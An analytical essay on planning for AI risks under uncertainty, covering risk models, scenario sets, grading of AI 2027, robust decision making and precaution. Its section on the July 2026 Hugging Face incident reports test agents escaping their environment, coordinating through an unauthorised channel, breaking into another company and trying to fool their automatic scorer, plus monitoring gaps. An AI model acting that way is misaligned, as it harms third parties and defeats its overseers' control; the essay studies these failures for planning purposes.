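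The comparison is harder when attackers have several routes. Suppose two independent routes have success rates of 40% and 30%, so the chance that at least one works is 58%. Completely blocking the 40% route reduces this to 30%. Halving the chance that attackers succeed at a later step that both routes need reduces it to 29%, a nearly equal benefit. But if the analysts missed a route, blocking one of the known routes reduces the risk by less than the model predicts. A safeguard on the common step still halves the risk, as long as the missed route also depends on that step. Planners should therefore give some preference to safeguards that would work against many attacks.

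Jackson and colleagues argue in their workshop paper that whether several models rank safeguards in the same order may matter more than whether their totals are accurate. This is a sensible standard for choosing among safeguards, provided the models rest on different assumptions. If they all omit the same reaction by attackers, they may all rank the same ineffective safeguard highly. A ranking by expected harm can also undervalue protection against rare disasters if the estimates leave out the tail.

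Breaking an estimate into factors also shows where experts disagree. Suppose one expert's estimate of total harm is 12 times another's. If her estimate of the number of attackers is twice as high, of their chance of success 1.2 times as high, and of the damage per attack five times as high, most of the disagreement is about damage. The two can then look for better data on losses instead of arguing about AI in general. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues found that experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while estimates of damage have no upper limit.

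A large disagreement is worth resolving only if it could change a decision. If a safeguard is worthwhile under either expert's damage estimate, a planner can adopt it without waiting for more data. Research money is better spent on a factor whose plausible values would lead to different choices.

Experiments can sometimes measure such a factor directly. Uplift studies, such as the laboratory trial with novices, show how much access to AI improves people's performance at a task. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before uplift studies in cybersecurity begin, so that they can check their experts' estimates against the results.

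Some of their predictions can be checked against real crime. One of their models implies that the number of certain ransomware attacks per attacker will rise substantially once AI can solve nearly all the tasks in one of the benchmarks. They expect security companies to be able to see a rise that large. If it doesn't appear, the estimates need revision, but if it does, the cause may be unclear because criminals' methods and AI abilities are changing at the same time. Even a clearly confirmed prediction would support the method only for a crime that already happens often enough to count.

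## Scenarios and plans that do not depend on one probability

A causal risk model needs a number for every step, and for an unprecedented disaster many of those numbers are guesses. Planners can instead describe several ways events could unfold and look for a plan that would work tolerably in most of them. Analysts at RAND wrote scenarios of nuclear war in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell made the method popular in business around the time of the 1973 oil crisis. Planners who work this way still need to know something about probabilities, but often only whether a risk is above a certain level.

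### How planners build a set of scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, explains the usual steps for building scenarios. The office made its first set in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. It listed factors that are very important to the future of AI and hard to predict, and settled on five: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each factor it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. Staff checked every outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that made no sense. Experts voted on the remaining 13 and kept the five they found most diverse and informative. The office then wrote a full narrative for each.

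For the 2026 edition, the office added job losses as a sixth factor and scored each factor from 1 to 5. That allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and the office describes five of them without giving their likelihoods. It also leaves out anything the British government might do, so that departments can test their own policies against each future.

A set of scenarios can add to a forecast by showing officials who assume slower AI progress would mean less danger that it might not. Progress slows in two of the five futures, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". Security measures contain most of the harm in "Slow Burn", but in "Open Frontier" powerful models are freely available, attackers outpace defenders, and operators sometimes lose control of their systems.

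Other organisations have produced similar sets of scenarios. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five futures from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four from the OECD. Nobody can yet score these sets for accuracy, because most of the outcomes are set in 2030 and scenarios without probabilities can't be wrong in the way a forecast can. The closest thing to an assessment is the British office's review of its own 2023 work. The office concluded that the original factors still captured the main uncertainties, but it rewrote all the narratives.

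Officials can use a finished set of scenarios in several ways. In a stress test, they test a policy against each one and note where it fails. In backcasting, they choose a future they want and work back to the decisions that would lead there. In a reverse stress test, which British regulators introduced for banks after the 2008 financial crisis, a bank assumes that it has collapsed and works out which events could have caused this. An AI developer could likewise assume that a system it was testing had broken into another company's computers. The system would have needed a way out of the test environment and enough time before anyone noticed, and the developer can check for both without estimating how likely a break-in is.

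Tabletop exercises add people and time pressure to a written scenario. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on three that RAND Europe and its partners ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional, government-backed AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. Officials in such an exercise can discover that nobody knows who has the authority to shut a system down, which a written scenario could easily miss.

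### Whether scenarios improve judgement

There is little controlled evidence on how well scenario methods work. In his introduction to disaster research, Nathaniel Cooke calls the lack of rigorous evaluation a major research gap. He adds that people use these methods to avoid the problems they foresee, so a good scenario may help prevent the events it describes.

The best-known experiments suggest that scenarios can make probability estimates worse. In the 1990s, Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other experts about the future of Canada and Japan, and had some of them work through detailed scenarios first. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that these experts then gave higher probabilities to many different futures, and that their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. Open-minded experts, who were otherwise better forecasters, were more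 prone to this than those who relied on one big idea, probably because they could find something plausible in every scenario.

If an expert gives three competing futures probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40%, an analyst can divide each by the total of 150% to get 40%, 33% and 27%. The probabilities then add up to 100%, but this can't correct for one story having been more vivid than the others.

The same tendency can be useful when people are overconfident. In experiments published in 1993, Paul Schoemaker found that working with scenarios could lead people to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities. Since people's ranges are usually too narrow, that is probably an improvement. It therefore seems best to use scenarios to find out what could happen and how far a quantity could move, and to get any probabilities separately, ideally from people who have not just spent a day imagining one future.

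The evidence for acting out a conflict is better. Kesten Green gave people disguised descriptions of eight real disputes, such as strikes and takeover battles. Groups who played the parties reached the actual decision about 60% of the time. People who only predicted the decision, including experts in game theory, were right about 30% of the time, hardly better than chance. This supports using games to explore how ministers and companies would react to an AI crisis. It is much weaker evidence for games in which somebody plays the AI, because an AI may behave in ways no person would.

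### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

Some authors write one detailed scenario and invite readers to check it. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, describes month by month how AI might progress from 2025 to the end of 2027. They warned that much of it was guesswork. In the scenario, an AI company automates programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence in 2027.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its first-year predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The table gives some of the results.

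| What they predicted for 2025 | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | By June | By October |
| Leading company's head start over US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The test score was 72% when they wrote, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. They compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's for each measurable prediction and estimated that overall progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 become about 32, which moves the start of the scenario's final acceleration to late 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to mid-2028.

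The grade depends on the method of averaging. The authors averaged within each category before combining the categories, because seven of their 15 predictions concerned computing power. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The grade also depends on how one treats an error in one of their original graphs. The length of programming tasks that AI can handle had grown at 66% of the pace shown in the graph, but at 104% of the pace predicted by the model behind it. Their reasons for these choices are sensible, but anyone who plans to grade a scenario should publish the grading rule alongside the scenario.

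*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outsider's assessment of another well-known AI forecast, avoids part of this problem. It rates eight predictions from the 2024 essay: three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

Good grades for AI 2027's 2025 predictions lend little support to the dramatic acceleration it forecasts, because somebody who expected AI progress to level off in 2027 could have made most of the same predictions for 2025. The authors doubt that the evidence at the end of 2026 will show whether the acceleration is about to begin. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is safe until something goes badly wrong.

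### What planners had described before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hard cybersecurity problems got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages through an unauthorised channel, and some 700 of them joined the attack, which peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data were affected. It did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

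Several documents published before July had described parts of such an event.

| Document | Date | What it described | Main difference from the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | AI that can hack on its own | Expected in January 2027 |
| IST's tabletop exercises | April and June 2025 | Loss of control at a leading AI developer | An exercise, with no forecast attached |
| SaferAI's cyber risk models | December 2025 | Nine kinds of AI-assisted attack | All the attackers were people |
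| IST's warning scale | February 2026 | Signs that an AI system is escaping control | No date or probability |
| "Open Frontier" scenario | 15 June 2026 | Rogue AI systems coordinating vast numbers of copies | Set in 2030 |

IST is the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The date for AI 2027 comes from *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, which judged that real systems were already ahead of the scenario on hacking. The AI 2027 team had been less sure when it graded its own scenario in early 2026. It thought AI was very good at helping human hackers but found it unclear how well AI could hack on its own.

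The scenarios did better here than the numerical models. SaferAI's formula begins with the number of attackers, meaning people who decide to commit a crime, so it could not represent an attack that nobody ordered. Scenario writers could include one in a sentence because they didn't have to estimate anything.

That freedom also makes the scenarios' success less impressive. Suppose 100 scenarios are in circulation and each has an independent 5% chance of loosely resembling the next surprising incident. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. A stricter test is whether the scenarios were specific enough to prepare anyone. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, had followed the news of the incident and still began with what she calls a fundamentally incorrect picture of it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that she had expected a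 few agents acting separately to steal the answers to their test. But the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and most of those that joined the attack were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. She was also surprised that some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group.

People also disagree about whether the incident belongs with the "rogue AI" scenarios. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, and one that has escaped its servers and is working to evade human control. By that definition, the British scenario describes something worse that hasn't happened yet. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the security company Recorded Future, blames weak oversight more than new AI abilities. Cotra, by contrast, thinks the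 incident was more than halfway from the petty cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That estimate is hard to check because nobody knows what a full takeover would look like.

The most useful warning concerned monitoring. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (IST, 2026) reports that IST's 2025 exercises had already shown developers' monitoring and response lagging well behind what AI systems could do. IST compared the July incident with several others and found that in all of them some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the systems had some route to the internet. A developer could have found all three conditions with a reverse stress test. This suggests that the main weakness was in acting on scenarios, and that checking those conditions would have helped more than writing more scenarios.

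Past experience was also misleading. According to IST, earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle in the test environment and given up, so a record of their behaviour would have shown no break-outs. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which its models had reached outside organisations' systems. The earliest was in April. If such runs occurred at random, a sample of 1,000 would have had a 96% chance of containing none. Milder versions of the British scenario had therefore already happened, unnoticed, when the Government Office for Science published it.

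### When a bound on the probability is enough

A planner who accepts that a shock is possible still has to decide how much to spend on protection. Suppose a government is considering a safeguard against a serious AI incident. The figures here are invented and could be in billions of dollars. Without the safeguard, the government pays nothing in a quiet period and 100 after a shock. With it, the government pays 5 in a quiet period and 20 after a shock, and both amounts include the cost of the safeguard.

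If *p* is the probability of a shock, the expected cost is 100*p* without the safeguard and 5(1 − *p*) + 20*p* with it. The safeguard is cheaper when

100*p* > 5 + 15*p*, or *p* > 5/85 ≈ 6%

If one adviser estimates the probability at 10% and another at 40%, both estimates lead to the same decision, so months spent narrowing the gap would be wasted. The government needs to know only whether the probability is above 6%, which is easier to determine than the probability itself.

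The 6% threshold is only as reliable as the cost and damage estimates used to calculate it. If the safeguard prevented half as much damage as expected, the threshold would double to about 12%. If the shock caused 1,000 in damage instead of 100 and the safeguard still prevented 85% of it, the threshold would fall to about 0.6%. The shape of the tail therefore still matters, because a fat tail raises the average damage and lowers the probability at which the safeguard becomes worthwhile.

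Sometimes the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, as the 2022 tournament's estimates of extinction risk from AI do in the economist Jones's model. The threshold then makes a vague dispute precise but doesn't resolve it.

### Robust decision making

When many quantities are uncertain, planners can use a computer to test the same kind of choice. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a method called robust decision making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), and water authorities in the western United States have since used it to plan for drought. Analysts list possible plans, calculate how each would perform in many futures, look for the conditions in which a plan fails, revise it to cope with those conditions and test it again.

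The safeguard example shows the steps with only eight futures. Each combines a 1% or 10% chance of a shock, damage of 100 or 1,000, and a safeguard that either works as designed, preventing 85% of the damage, or mostly fails, preventing 10%. The original plan costs 5. The last two columns give each plan's average saving compared with doing nothing.

| Chance of a shock | Damage | Safeguard | Original plan | Revised plan |
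|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | Works | −4.2 | −5.2 |
| 10% | 100 | Works | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 1,000 | Works | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1,000 | Works | 80 | 79 |
| 1% | 100 | Mostly fails | −4.9 | −5.4 |
| 10% | 100 | Mostly fails | −4 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1,000 | Mostly fails | −4 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1,000 | Mostly fails | 5 | 59 |

The original plan loses money in four of the eight futures, and in three of those four the safeguard mostly fails. Suppose the planner adds a backup that raises the plan's cost by 1 and ensures that the two safeguards together prevent at least 65% of the damage. The revised plan saves money in six of the eight futures. It loses money only when both the chance of a shock and the damage are low, and then by little more than 5. The planner can identify which weakness to repair without deciding which future is most likely.

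Real studies test a plan against thousands of possible futures, then use a search program to describe in simple terms when it fails, such as "when demand grows by more than 2% a year and imports fall". Experts can then discuss whether that combination is plausible, which is a narrower question than how probable a disaster is.

However, "six out of eight" is not a probability. Adding ten more futures with small, unlikely shocks would change the result to six out of 18 for the same plan. The choice of futures can therefore reintroduce the judgement that the method was meant to avoid. Analysts can reduce the problem by reporting which futures a plan fails in instead of how often it fails, and by letting opponents of the plan add futures of their own. A future that nobody has thought of will still be missing, as it is from a causal model.

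### Regret, margins, reserves and warnings

Planners who don't want to use probabilities can apply a fixed rule to the costs. One rule picks the plan with the lowest worst-case cost. Another, called minimax regret, compares each plan's cost in each possible future with the cost of the best plan for that future, and picks the plan whose largest extra cost is smallest. The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the government could also ban the technology, at a cost of 18 whether or not there would have been a shock.

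| Plan | Cost without a shock | Cost after a shock | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0 | 100 | 82 |
| Safeguard | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Ban | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The worst-case rule favours the ban, which costs at most 18, compared with 20 for the safeguard. Under the ban, the government would pay an extra 13 in every quiet period to save 2 after a shock, which lowers the average cost only if the chance of a shock is above 87%. Minimax regret favours the safeguard, which never costs more than 5 above the best choice.

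But under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody should choose can reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose a company proposes to rush the technology out, which would earn 90 without a shock and cost 1,000 after one. The largest regret is then 982 for rushing, 108 for the ban, 95 for the safeguard and 90 for no safeguard. The rule now favors having no safeguard, even though the costs with and without the safeguard have not changed. A lobbyist could exploit this by inventing tempting alternatives. It seems wiser to use regret as a check on a plan chosen for other reasons.

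Engineers more often add a safety margin. An extra half metre on a dyke protects against moderate errors in the model, whatever their cause. An AI developer could likewise stop well below the level of ability it considers dangerous. But the margin has to be larger than the measurement error, and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR counted cheating. A margin also doesn't protect against a new kind of danger, just as a higher dyke doesn't help in an earthquake.

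Reserves are more flexible, because money, spare equipment and trained staff can help with a shock that nobody predicted. But they help only if somebody survives to use them and knows what to do. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that extensive work addresses how to prevent loss of control over AI, but very little addresses what to do once it has happened. The paper proposes a framework for containing uncontrolled AI systems and preparing infrastructure and institutions in advance. Without such a plan, reserves may sit unused during the days when they would help most.

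Planners can use a warning trigger to put off a safeguard until there is a sign of danger. Intelligence agencies have long used lists of warning signs, and IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts their method to AI. The signs include deception and the acquisition of resources without permission. IST's scale runs from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental breakdown of control). IST places the July incident at Level 2 because the behaviour had spread from test systems to real ones and several signs pointed the same way.

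A trigger's value depends on how early the warning sign appears. In the safeguard example, suppose a warning comes in time for 80% of shocks, and 10% of quiet periods produce a false alarm. Installing the safeguard only after a warning then costs 0.5 + 35.5*p* on average, where *p* is the probability of a shock. This is the cheapest plan if *p* is between about 0.8% and 22%. If a warning comes in time for only 30% of shocks, the range shrinks to between 2% and 7%, and at higher probabilities the government should install the safeguard at once. In July, OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done until a week after the attack peaked, so a trigger tied to its own monitoring would have come too late.

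IST's *Q&A* (2026) predicted that control over AI would slip away "gradually, and then suddenly." The July incident broadly fits that description. The activity that led to it had begun in May, and OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Planners should therefore respond to weak signs with some action, such as a closer review, and keep expensive measures for strong ones.

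### Acting on "cannot rule out"

A few weeks later, OpenAI acted without giving a probability. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began a limited release two days later.

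A "cannot rule out" rule reverses the usual burden of proof by making inconclusive tests a reason to stop. A rule that requires action only when a model is shown to be dangerous would let the developer continue, and tests of the most capable models are often inconclusive. Stopping seems right when a pause of a few weeks would do much less harm than a serious attack. In this case, OpenAI's own later rating also showed that the caution was justified, though one case can't show how often such pauses would turn out to be unnecessary.

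The rule needs a stated probability bound, because nobody can rule anything out completely. Without one, a cautious developer could never release anything, and a careless one could declare a danger ruled out whenever that was convenient. If a safeguard is worthwhile when the probability of failure is above 6%, the 3/*n* rule implies that a developer could reasonably do without it after about 50 independent and realistic trials with no failure. A bound of one in a thousand would require about 3,000 such trials.

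It also matters who decides that a trigger has been reached. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that, after the July incident, Platformer asked OpenAI whether the model involved met the company's Critical standard and received no answer that day. A company that writes the rule, runs the tests and interprets the results can postpone an expensive decision at any of these stages. The commitment would be more credible if an outside evaluator could declare the trigger reached.

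### The costs of precaution

Every calculation so far has treated the cost of a safeguard as small and known, but critics of precaution point out that it often isn't. If the safeguard also delayed medical advances and other benefits worth 30, its cost would be 35 instead of 5, and the government should adopt it only if the chance of a shock were above 41%. Such delays are easy to leave out of the calculation because the people who would have benefited usually never learn what they missed.

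A precaution can weaken protection against the danger it is meant to address. Platformer reports complaints that Hugging Face could not use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself against the agents, and had to rely on Chinese models. Planners can still use safeguards, but they should test each one against scenarios in which defenders need the same tools as attackers. This objection is weaker against measures that are easy to reverse, such as a short pause or better monitoring, than against a permanent ban.

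### When remote catastrophes dominate

The hardest objection is the "dismal theorem" that the economist Martin Weitzman proved in his 2009 paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He showed that if the uncertainty about future losses has a fat enough tail, and money becomes ever more valuable as people get poorer, society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount today for one extra unit of consumption guaranteed in the future.

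A simple example shows why. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth 1/*C*² to someone whose consumption is *C*, so a person with a tenth of today's consumption values it 100 times as much. Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 0.1% chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 0.01% chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. The contributions to the average value of a guaranteed future dollar are

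1% × 100 = 1, 0.1% × 10,000 = 10, 0.01% × 1,000,000 = 100

and each further step adds ten times as much as the one before. The total has no limit, and the least likely outcomes account for almost all of it.

One way to make the value of the guaranteed dollar finite is to set a floor below which consumption can't fall, but the value then depends on the floor. In the example, the dollar is worth about 13 dollars today if the floor is a hundredth of today's consumption, and about 123 if it is a thousandth. No data can show which floor is right, so Weitzman took the theorem as a warning against cost-benefit studies that leave out the tail and then report a precise result, not as a reason to spend everything on climate policy.

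William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, in particular that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People accept small risks of death every day for modest gains, which they would not do if they saw the worst outcome as infinitely bad. Robert Pindyck argued that if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one, because the size and likelihood of moderate disasters matter too. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange pointed out that the theorem is about the value of a dollar guaranteed to arrive in every future. No real policy can guarantee that. A dollar spent on sea walls, for example, may be worth nothing in the worst futures.

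These replies remove the infinite result, but a milder problem remains. Suppose the imagined shock costs one million instead of 100, while the safeguard still costs 5 and prevents 85% of the damage. The safeguard is then worthwhile at any probability above about six in a million. A worst-case rule would ignore the probability and approve even a safeguard that costs almost as much as the damage it prevents. Under such rules, people can justify a safeguard simply by describing a bigger disaster.

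Planners can limit this by setting a total budget for remote threats and by asking whether each proposed safeguard would work in the scenario used to justify it. They can also favor measures that help with smaller, more common shocks, as better monitoring of AI agents would. A bound helps most when it falls in a range that evidence and experience can inform, such as 6%. At six in a million, experts would have to judge the kind of probability that people estimate worst.
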